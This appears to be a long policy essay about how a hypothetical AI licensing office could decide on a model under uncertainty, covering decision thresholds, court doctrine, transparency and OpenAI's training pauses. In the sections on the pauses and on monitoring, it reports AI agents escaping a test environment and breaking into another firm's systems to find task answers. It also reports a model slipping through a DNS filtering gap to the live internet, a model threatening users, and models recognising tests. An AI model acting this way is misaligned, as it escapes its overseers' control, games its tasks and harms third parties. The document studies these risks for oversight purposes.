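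Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies said. Companies have legitimate secrets, and safety researchers can break reasonable rules. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who saw the dismissals may become more cautious with evaluators, who would then learn less.

SB 53 may not help much in such cases, because it protects disclosures to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a private evaluator such as METR. A regulator that relies on outside evaluators should get the rules in writing before the work starts, including which staff may talk to the evaluators, what they may discuss, and who resolves any objections from the company. The regulator should also give employees a way to contact it directly.

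### Letting AI judge AI

A regulator short of experts will be tempted to use AI models instead. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

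Models do much worse when they have to judge research. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Tossing a coin for each pair would give a score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so even the best model was only just distinguishable from guesswork. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

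The two results are compatible. The automated researchers had a score to improve, so they could try many ideas and keep whatever worked. Nobody has a similar score for whether a safety proposal is sound, and the experts' labels are opinions. Much of the Office's work also lacks such a score. Officials can use an AI model to search the applicant's logs for unexpected network connections or to repeat the applicant's calculations, because they can check the answers. They should be much warier of asking a model whether the safety case is convincing, especially if the applicant made the model, because they would then be taking the developer's word again.

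Even when officials can check an AI's answers, it can be hard to measure how much it misses. Suppose the Office has 10,000 transcripts, ten of which contain an attempted attack. Its AI reader catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts, so it flags nine attacks and about 100 harmless transcripts. Officials can read those 109 transcripts in a few days instead of spending months on all 10,000, but they will miss one attack. If they also read 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts, they have only about a 3% chance of finding it. They would learn more about the AI reader's miss rate by planting 100 attacks of their own among the transcripts, ideally written by people who have not seen how the AI reader works.

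## Deciding while understanding is incomplete

On the ninetieth day, the Model Licensing Office still does not know whether the applicant's model is sound. If it approves the model, patients bear a risk that nobody can measure well. If it refuses, hospitals keep their old software for another year, and attackers can keep breaking into it with other tools. Either decision could be right. People on both sides can cite the Office's ignorance, but ignorance alone is not a reason to approve or refuse the model.

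### Acting too early and waiting too long

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". It arises because AI systems change quickly but evidence about their effects takes time to collect, and it is worst where scientific understanding is weakest. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or even harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

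David Collingridge described an older version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow", in a passage that Genus and Stirling (2018) quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge's example was the car. In the 1900s, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. A UCLA Law Review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains why control gets harder. People and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and those with an interest in keeping it then resist change. For example, a hospital that has let a model run its network for three years and has laid off its own technicians will resist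 any attempt to withdraw the model.

The two versions differ in what makes waiting dangerous. In the evidence dilemma, harm may occur while the government waits. In Collingridge's version, the government also loses its power to act as it waits. Publishing a model's weights is an extreme case, because control over the model is lost within hours.

Collingridge thought control was still possible. As Genus and Stirling explain, he recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that still perform acceptably when people make mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. He also thought people could avoid big mistakes by learning from similar decisions about other technologies, even when they knew little about the one at hand. For the Office, this would mean discouraging hospitals from all relying on one model, and requiring each to keep a way of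 working without it.

### What the probabilities imply

Suppose the release of a sound model is worth 1 to the country, the release of an unsound one costs 20, and refusal counts as zero. If *p* is the probability that the model is unsound, the expected value of release is

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 20 = 1 − 21*p*

The expected value of release is positive only when *p* is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. After 100 clean tests, *p* was 0.15%, 8.4% or 16.7%, depending on how well an unsound model could recognise the tests. The Office should therefore release the model if an unsound model could recognise none of them, and refuse it in the other two cases. At 8.4%, release has an expected value of about −0.76.

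More generally, if a sound release is worth *B* and an unsound one causes a loss of *L*, release is justified when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). In the table, *B* is 1 and *L* varies.

| Cost of an unsound release | Release if *p* is below | At 0.15% | At 8.4% | At 16.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | Release | Release | Release |
| 10 | 9.1% | Release | Release | Refuse |
| 20 | 4.8% | Release | Refuse | Refuse |
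| 1,000 | 0.1% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Counting refusal as zero is a choice too. If another year of old software would leave the country worse off by 1, the Office should release the model whenever 1 − 21*p* exceeds −1, which raises the threshold to 2/21, or about 9.5%. A model with an 8.4% chance of being unsound would then get its licence, although nobody had learned anything new about it.

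No test could show that the harm from an unsound release should be set at 20 rather than 10, and testers have no special knowledge of that question. The people who gain are also not always the people who lose. Adding the two figures treats a benefit to one hospital as making up for a theft from another hospital's patients, who may disagree. Someone with the authority to decide for all of them has to choose the values before the test results arrive. In a democracy, that means the legislature or a body it has given the job. Otherwise, an official who wanted to approve the model at 8.4% could set the harm at 10 after seeing the results.

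The Office can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to wait for more evidence. The extra check in the earlier example exposes half of all unsound models and never flags a sound one. If a model with an 8.4% chance of being unsound passes, that chance falls to about 4.4%, just below the threshold, so the check could change the Office's decision. The check's expected value is 0.916 × 1 − 0.042 × 20, or about 0.08, so it is worth running if the loss from the delay is smaller. If the chance started at 16.7%, it would still be about 9.1% after a pass. The Office would refuse that model whatever the result, so this check alone would not justify making the hospitals wait.

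### Whether a speculative risk can justify a restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to calculations like these when they concern catastrophes that have never happened. In the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts open models, for example, owes an explanation to the researchers and companies that lose access to them. It could base one on how often similar things have happened before, or on a well-tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is available for human extinction caused by AI, which leaves only personal hunches expressed as numbers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes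 a passage from Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* in which they call estimating such a probability "not meaningful".

The Office's 8.4% estimate came from an assumption that the model had a 20% chance of being unsound before anyone tested it. An official who started from 10% would reach about 3.9% after the same tests and would approve the model. The developer could fairly ask why it should lose a product because an official assumed 20% instead of 10%.

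But patients could ask a similar question about an approval. If reasonable people can reject the belief that the model is dangerous, they can also reject the belief that it is safe, and a patient cannot opt out of having records on a hospital's computers. Defenders of Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that a state needs a special justification for using force, but does not itself harm anyone by leaving a company alone. That reply is stronger where no licensing law exists. Once the law forbids release without the Office's signature, signing is also an act of the state, and the state must justify it to the people exposed to the risk.

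The objection is also narrow, because Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about extinction, for which there is no track record. Testers can, however, measure whether a model can break into a copy of a hospital's network, and models have since attacked real organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that would be worth having across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Better security for the hospitals' old software would be one such policy, though the Office has no power to buy it.

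### Watching closely and intervening fast

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), a chartered engineer who blogs as prof serious reaches a similar view from engineering practice. The engineer's main worry is that uncertainty will justify a restriction, which will then prevent the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. Rules can also get built into the technology, so a country may find it fairly easy to repeal a rule about how models store data but hard to rebuild the systems designed around it. Some of the losses are hard to see, because people don't campaign for applications that the rules kept from being developed.

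prof serious proposes an observatory instead, staffed by people with the technical skill to see how a technology is being used. It would receive data, reports of incidents and near misses, and complaints from people affected, and would have a direct route to a body able to change a system or restrict a use quickly. This is not a proposal to wait for victims. Evidence from tests and near misses should allow action before anyone suffers harm.

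This approach depends on intervening faster than the harm occurs, which is difficult when a model can copy thousands of records in minutes. It cannot work at all once a model's weights are published. It also leaves open how the observatory would get its data. Companies may not volunteer embarrassing records, and compelling them to do so would already require some form of regulation.

Casper and colleagues build their case on this last point. They value evidence but think that demanding a great deal of it before any action favours doing nothing. In their view, the available evidence is biased towards what companies choose to disclose, what is easy to measure and what has happened before. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Without a duty to report, regulators lack the evidence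 they need to justify imposing one. prof serious worries about the same circularity in the opposite direction.

A clean record can mislead as well. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it broke up in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for the chance that a run of successes will continue, would have helped correct this. Under the rule, an observer with no prior opinion should still put the chance of failure on the tenth flight at 1 in 11 after nine successes.

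Casper and colleagues argue that industries have often asked for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They compare his statement with similar remarks about AI. They also report that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that it did not list.

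The comparison with tobacco is limited, because doctors in 1965 already had large studies linking smoking to cancer, and people who fear a takeover by AI have nothing equivalent. A request for evidence can also be reasonable even if an interested party makes it. The seventeen had asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal policy", which seems sensible, since a duty to report accidents commits a country to much less than a ban does. Casper and colleagues mostly want less committal measures. They list 15 goals for regulators that would help people to identify and study risks, and think that seven jurisdictions, including the EU, China and the United States, could all do more to meet them. The engineer and the three researchers largely agree on this, and Narayanan and Kapoor have little reason to object, because such measures restrict hardly anyone.

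### Prohibition until it is safe

Advocates of prohibition think it may be too dangerous to continue development while gathering evidence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably.

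The argument rests on irreversibility. People can withdraw a hospital tool once they see it is faulty, but they cannot withdraw a system that is outside everyone's control. This makes *L* enormous in the formula *B*/(*B* + *L*), so even a tiny probability of that outcome rules out release. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest here. If the imagined loss is large enough, the same reasoning would forbid almost anything for which someone could invent a terrible outcome, so the probability needs independent support.

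The statement's two conditions at least match two separate questions about legitimacy, since scientists can judge whether a system is controllable and the public can say whether it wants one. A regulator that used a private threshold would leave out the second question. But the conditions are vague. Nobody has said who would count the scientists or what share of them makes a consensus, and a few determined sceptics can keep most disputes going for decades. prof serious would add that a prohibition may block the experiments needed to reach agreement. Advocates can answer that researchers could still study today's models, though the lessons might not carry over to something much more capable.

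The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, differs from the statement in how long its ban would last. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the ban as permanent, and the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains no provision for lifting it if scientists agree or the public approves. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

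Under the summary, a system counts as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet the first definition. The second is closer to what most advocates fear, but testers would struggle to show that a model met it without running the experiment the ban is meant to prevent.

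A ban in one country would also do little about the others, so the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, an earlier press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have each expressed support for a pause or slowdown if others joined in. But President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

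### What courts expect of an authority that is unsure

Courts have long had to judge officials who acted without knowing enough. Their rules are a good guide to what a hypothetical regulator should know and write down, though they would not bind it. In June 1983 the US Supreme Court decided two such cases.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* concerned a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The road safety agency withdrew the rule after learning that manufacturers planned to fit belts that owners could detach, because it was no longer sure the rule would save lives. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. Reciting the words "substantial uncertainty" was not enough to justify the withdrawal. The agency had not considered requiring airbags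 alone, and it had dismissed the belts too quickly, since many people would leave an automatic belt attached out of inertia.

The Court rejected the agency's argument that withdrawing a rule was like never making one and so deserved lighter scrutiny. It went further in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), after the Environmental Protection Agency had declined to regulate greenhouse gases partly because of scientific uncertainty. The Court said that if the uncertainty was too great for a reasoned judgement, the EPA had to say so. American courts are still generally more reluctant to review a failure to act than an action.

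The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. Nobody could be sure of that, because no permanent store existed. The Court upheld the assumption because the Commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose and balanced it with cautious assumptions elsewhere. It said judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

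In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the European Court of First Instance upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The Council of the European Union had banned it for fear that resistant bacteria would spread to people, although its own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The court held that authorities need not wait for proof that a risk is real, but may not act on "mere conjecture". They need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and if they depart from their experts' advice, they must give reasons that meet at least the same scientific standard.

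The court also separated the scientific assessment from the decision about how much risk society should accept, which belongs to the political authorities. It said that scientific legitimacy is "not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". Estlund reaches much the same conclusion when he asks what makes the expert boss.

To satisfy these courts, the Office would have to show in its file that it considered the obvious alternatives to a refusal, such as a limited licence, as *State Farm* requires. Following *Baltimore Gas*, it should also state that it started from a 20% probability, explain why, and say that starting from 10% would have reversed the result. *Pfizer* would let it refuse the model before any hospital had suffered an attack, because the hacking tests are evidence of a danger, but it could not refuse just because an official had imagined a catastrophe that no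 data supported. The file should also name whoever set the loss from an unsound release at 20.

None of the three judgments requires an authority to understand the mechanism behind a risk. The Council did not know how often resistance would pass from chickens to people, and the Commission could not say how buried waste would behave over thousands of years. Judges looked at how honestly each had handled its ignorance. Courts ask much less of the American Congress, whose economic laws they can uphold on rational speculation alone. If Congress passed the Sanders and Casar bill, its sponsors would not need the kind of record an agency would need to impose the same ban.

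### Measures that can be undone

The Office can also grant a limited licence, a middle option between full release and refusal. Suppose this licence, which keeps the model away from patient records and lets the developer switch it off remotely, would bring only 0.3 of the benefit but reduce the harm from an unsound model from 20 to 2. The threshold for the chance that the model is unsound would then be 0.3/2.3, or about 13%. A model with an 8.4% chance of being unsound would pass, and the expected value of licensing it would be about 0.11. A model with a 16.7% chance would still fail.

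Staged release limits how often a model is used rather than what it may access. Suppose a model secretly attacks something once in every 100,000 tasks. At 10,000 tasks a day, the hospitals would have about a 95% chance of at least one attack within a month, and should expect about three. At a million tasks a day, they should expect about ten on the first day. Staging therefore reduces the number of attacks that happen before the problem is found, provided that someone notices them. It does not help much against a model that would behave well until it had wider access, and by the last stage customers may depend on the model so heavily that the regulator finds it hard to return to an earlier one.

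Limits on use don't depend on anyone noticing a harm, so they protect better against harms that stay hidden. Their weakness is that customers who find them inconvenient will ask for exceptions. For example, a hospital whose network fails on a Friday night will be tempted to give the model full access until Monday.

An institution that fixes a trigger in advance commits to a response before it knows whom the response will hurt. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks that describe how they will manage risks from more capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards before release when a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, and also during development when it reaches "Critical".

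In August 2026, after preliminary tests of Astra, a model in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its framework requires action at that point, without proof that the model has reached the threshold, so OpenAI tightened security and slowed development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After more tests, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. A trigger of the form "we cannot rule it out" puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which is in the best position to reduce that uncertainty. But such a trigger binds a company only as far as the company wishes if the company can write, interpret and amend it.

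### OpenAI's two pauses

A pause stops work while people look for the cause of a problem. OpenAI has paused twice, and the two cases show how well a pause can work and who controls it. The first pause followed an attack on the company Hugging Face. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the firm's systems to look for the answers to their task, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), though Condon dates it to July.

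The second began after an incident on 20 September. A model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses. It reached a public chatbot through that gap. OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided on a wider pause, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports.

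| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might reach the Critical level | A model's unauthorised access to the live internet |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | All training and evaluation of the most capable models, and their use with tools |
| Length | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold afterwards | From about 25 September, some days after the affected run stopped, to 1 October |
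| Work required before resuming | Stronger and freshly attacked research environments, and wider monitoring | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further attempts by red-teamers to break out |

The first pause did not prevent the second incident. The security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient, as Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. But the company had also extended its monitoring, which worked, so the first pause was not a failure. In August OpenAI had aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff would then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false, or they would have to pause the work. In September the alert came after 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a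 Model Found the Internet* (2026).

By its own August timetable, OpenAI should have stopped the run about 45 minutes after the breach. It took about two hours and 45 minutes, nearly all of it after the alarm. This casts doubt on the idea of watching closely and intervening fast, because OpenAI owned the computers and had its own staff on call, and an outside observatory would have had neither advantage. In response, OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

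OpenAI's explanation of the second pause is a good example for regulators. Its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false, and OpenAI said it paused because the argument for continuing no longer held. Every safety case names assumptions like these, so a licence could require a pause whenever one of them proves false.

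The pauses are much weaker as examples of legitimate control. OpenAI decided when to stop, set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them, without needing anyone outside to agree. Under its framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI says the second pause ended on 1 October, but the company did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. For about three weeks, people who relied on the pause could have believed it was still in force.

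OpenAI expects to have to pause again, but a company that stops alone risks losing ground to competitors. OpenAI has said that it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if this means slower progress. Until such approaches are in place, each pause depends on a company's willingness to risk falling behind.

The Office can do better with the powers it already has. At 8.4% and a cost of 20, it would refuse general release and offer the hospitals a limited licence for one year. If the model reached a patient record or the monitor missed a planted attack, the Office would suspend the licence until testers who did not work for the developer had confirmed the repair. During the year, each hospital would have to keep enough technicians to run its network by hand. The licence would then lapse unless the developer applied again with new evidence.

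## Explaining the decision and letting people contest it

The Model Licensing Office has refused general release and offered the hospitals a one-year limited licence. The law requires it to publish its reasons, although nobody can explain why the model behaves as it does. It can still honestly report the rule it applied, the evidence it relied on, what it does not know, who decided, and what would reverse the decision. Its statement might read as follows.

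> The Office refuses general release of this model. It offers a one-year licence to hospitals that keep the model away from patient records and let the developer switch it off remotely. We may approve general release only if the chance that a model is unsound is below 4.8%. The legislature set that limit before this application arrived, by counting the harm from an unsound model as 20 times the benefit of a sound one. The limited licence would bring less benefit but much less harm, so its limit is higher, at 13%. Our testers gave the model 100 conduct tests, and it attacked nobody. It broke into a copy of a hospital's network when we asked it to, so an unsound model could do serious damage. We gave little weight to the developer's own 3,000 tests, because the model may have recognised them. We put the chance that the model is unsound at 8.4%, on two assumptions that we cannot verify. The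 first is a starting chance of 20%. If we had started from 10%, we would have reached 3.9% and approved general release. The second is that an unsound model would have a four-in-five chance of recognising each of our tests, independently of the others. If one clue would probably give away all the tests, the figure is nearly 17%, and we should not have offered even the limited licence. Neither we nor the developer can explain why the model behaves as it does. The board decided by five votes to two. We publish both dissents, and the employer and shareholdings of every expert we consulted. If the model passed a new check that exposes half of all unsound models, our estimate would fall below 4.8%. We will suspend the licence if the model reaches a patient record. Anyone affected, including patients, may ask the independent tribunal for a review within 30 days.

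This explanation gives the developer a good argument against the 20% and patients an equally good one about the tests. A more cautious official would have written that the Office had carefully considered all the evidence, which gives nobody anything to dispute. Officials may fear that such candour will reduce public trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people. Putting a numerical range around a statistic lowered trust in it only slightly, while a vague verbal warning lowered it more. The experiments used routine figures such as unemployment, however, and people may react differently when their own medical records are at risk.

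### Explaining the system instead of the model

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose explaining an algorithm by what its makers designed it to do and how well it does it. Their example is a football stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The owners would publish four kinds of information:

- the goals, such as preventing an attack without disrupting the match (value transparency)
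- how the designers turned those goals into something a computer can calculate (translation transparency)
- how well the system performs, for whom and under what conditions (performance transparency)
- proof that the owners apply the same system to everybody (consistency transparency).

Few supporters could follow how the software compares faces, but any of them could object if the vendor had to disclose that the software treats turning away an innocent supporter and admitting a terrorist as equally bad.

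The proposal is hard to apply to a frontier model because such a model has no single goal. One hospital uses it to draft newsletters and another to repair a network. The proposal is much easier to apply to the Office's licensing rule, where the factor of 20 translates a goal into a number that people can criticize once it is published. Consistency also matters. Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that allots scarce treatment by lottery but sets the lottery aside when the head physician's son needs treatment. The Office would be doing the same if it waived its limit for a well-connected developer. Performance is the hardest of the four to publish, because a few years without a disaster are little evidence about the risk of rare ones.

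In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk asks who gains power from an explanation. Counterfactual explanations, a popular kind, describe what would have changed the result. An immigration office might tell an applicant that more money in the bank would have secured a residence permit. That helps the applicant, but it also lets the state steer the applicant's life without defending its criteria. Pamuk imagines a child protection algorithm that tells parents to give up alcohol or move house if they want to keep their child. They would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. Each parent who complied would also make the algorithm's predictions look more accurate, which would make the algorithm harder to reform.

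Full transparency makes the public dependent on experts in a different way. People get too many parameters and calculations and too little help interpreting them. Experts, often the contractors who built the system, have to explain them. These experts can choose what to emphasise, and voters can't remove them. Pamuk does not reject transparency, but thinks it needs other checks on the experts' power.

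Pamuk's alternative is a "system-level justification". Officials could justify five aspects of an algorithmic decision: the result in one case, the rule that produced it, the choice of what the system should optimise, how well the designers trained it to do that, and its effects on different groups. Counterfactuals and transparency mostly concern the first two. Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on justifying the other three, in language the public can follow and in a forum where people can question them and punish bad answers. Citizens and officials would settle the standards through political argument rather than take them from existing law. She contrasts this with Lazar's account, which she reads as focusing mainly on whether officials followed proper procedures.

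Two of her cases show the difference. In 2020 the British government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign grades. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. The algorithm was properly authorised and, on Pamuk's account, broke no law. But the government had explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep each school's results in line with its past ones, so people could trace the unfairness to that choice. They protested, and the head of the exams regulator resigned. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was far more open about its child protection algorithm, publishing data and commissioning outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether it is biased, and Pamuk thinks officials never properly defended its trade-offs to the families it affects.

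Pamuk's approach improves the Office's statement in one respect. The sentence about a new check is a counterfactual explanation, which alone would only tell the developer how to get a licence. Stating the 4.8% limit and the reason for it also lets the developer, the hospitals and the patients argue that the limit is wrong. But people would still depend partly on experts. The dispute in Allegheny is partly about what the algorithm does, and publicly defending its goals would not settle that.

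### Who writes the rules

Abiri proposes three principles for earning perceived legitimacy. Integration means making rules in institutions that people already accept as authoritative. The Office could adopt its limits through ordinary public rule-making, with fixed dates for revision and a duty to answer petitions for change. Familiarity means giving reasons in forms people can learn to use, such as a plain-language rulebook at one permanent address, with a dated log of every change. Contestation means giving people a credible way to have a decision reviewed. An independent reviewer would have guaranteed access to the record and a published deadline, and the Office would keep a public register of appeals and of the rules it changed because of them.

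These measures could also make bad government look better. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021) in which legal form alone raised perceived legitimacy among respondents in China, even for online censorship. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an institution carries out consultation and review but changes nothing. The register of appeals would help to expose this. If it showed that an Office had heard 200 appeals and never altered a decision, the Office would be expected to explain why.

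*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) applies the idea of public authorship to the models themselves. Publishing Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets people see the principles, but neither publication nor better internal procedures can give the company the public authorisation it lacks. Abiri therefore wants the public to write the constitution that developers must use.

After a campaign of public education, anyone could submit proposals for the constitution. A small group of experts, officials and representatives would then draft it in private so that they could bargain, and the public or an elected body would ratify it. A special court would hear complaints that a model had broken the constitution, and developers would use its rulings to train later models. The state could shield developers from lawsuits if they comply, or fine them if they don't.

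Abiri's thought experiment assumes that such training works, which is doubtful because alignment training often fails to carry over to new situations, whoever writes the principles. Abiri also acknowledges that American courts might treat a compulsory constitution as compelled speech, and that developers might ignore small countries. Having the public write the principles would still settle who may choose a model's values, which no test of the model can do.

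### Judging experts who disagree

Suppose an engineer at the developer says that the model cannot recognise the Office's tests, and a university researcher says that it can. Patients cannot check for themselves which of them is right. Alvin Goldman considered this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that people with an ordinary education and internet access can judge whom to believe about climate change. Goldman's and Anderson's criteria work less well when developers employ most of the experts.

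| What a lay person can ask | Proposed by | What goes wrong when most experts work for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Does each side answer the other's objections? | Goldman and Anderson | Developers can cite internal data that outsiders cannot examine |
| How many other experts agree? | Goldman and Anderson | Colleagues may all be relying on the same test report |
| How well qualified is each expert? | Goldman and Anderson | The best qualified are often the developers' own staff |
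| Does the expert have a financial interest or a history of misleading people? | Goldman and Anderson | Nearly everyone has a salary or shares at stake |
| Has the expert been right before? | Goldman | Disasters are too rare to provide a record |
| Does the expert submit work to peer review? | Anderson | Companies publish much of their research themselves and choose what to release |

Goldman stresses that agreement among experts is weak evidence if they did not reach their views independently. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to call a model safe when it is safe as when it is not, and a reader starts with even odds. One favourable opinion raises the chance that the model is safe to 67%. Five independent ones raise it to 97%, because the odds double each time and reach 32 to 1. If the five opinions come from colleagues who all read the same report, the chance is still only 67%.

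Readers can partly make up for this by looking for experts who speak against their own interests. An engineer who calls an employer's product dangerous deserves more attention than one who praises it, although a warning can also advertise how powerful the product is. Goldman points out that people who cannot calculate an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. The Office could ask both experts to predict, before the licence begins, how often the monitor will halt the model in its first month. That would test their judgement on common events, but not on the rare ones that matter most. For those, the state would have to pay for its own experts and get them access to the models.

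Surveys suggest that many Americans doubt both companies and government on AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports on an August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults. In it, 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. More than half of the 1,013 AI experts Pew surveyed also had little or no confidence in either.

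The wording and timing of such questions matter. In March 2025, Pew asked roughly 3,600 Americans how far they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 44% expressed trust while 47% did not, according to *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). The earlier survey had asked about the government rather than the country, and the presidency changed hands between the two. Both surveys also predate the incidents of 2026. They measure only perceived legitimacy, but a regulator should expect many readers to be suspicious of its reasons.

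### When publishing the evidence would help attackers

On 2 December 2026, three US federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

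The case for withholding the methods is strong. Attackers could use them immediately, while the companies expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to newer standards. Openness had carried much less risk in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that no working system used. Outsiders could also verify that result easily. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the researchers could hand over the code and let anyone check that it recovered keys from a weaker version of the scheme. Subtler results are harder to check. Even when a computer has verified a proof, human experts may have to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

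In December the public had much less information. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in a separate notice the same day. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). Both could be true if the danger mainly concerns secrets that must stay safe for years, but a bank's security manager had to guess. Bitcoin owners also had to guess, because the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics that protects it.

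*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. The agency also saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation is more reliable than the companies' word alone because it has its own cryptographers and nothing to sell. But the United States, a close ally, briefed the agency, and the agency vouched only for the finding, not for the decision to keep the details secret.

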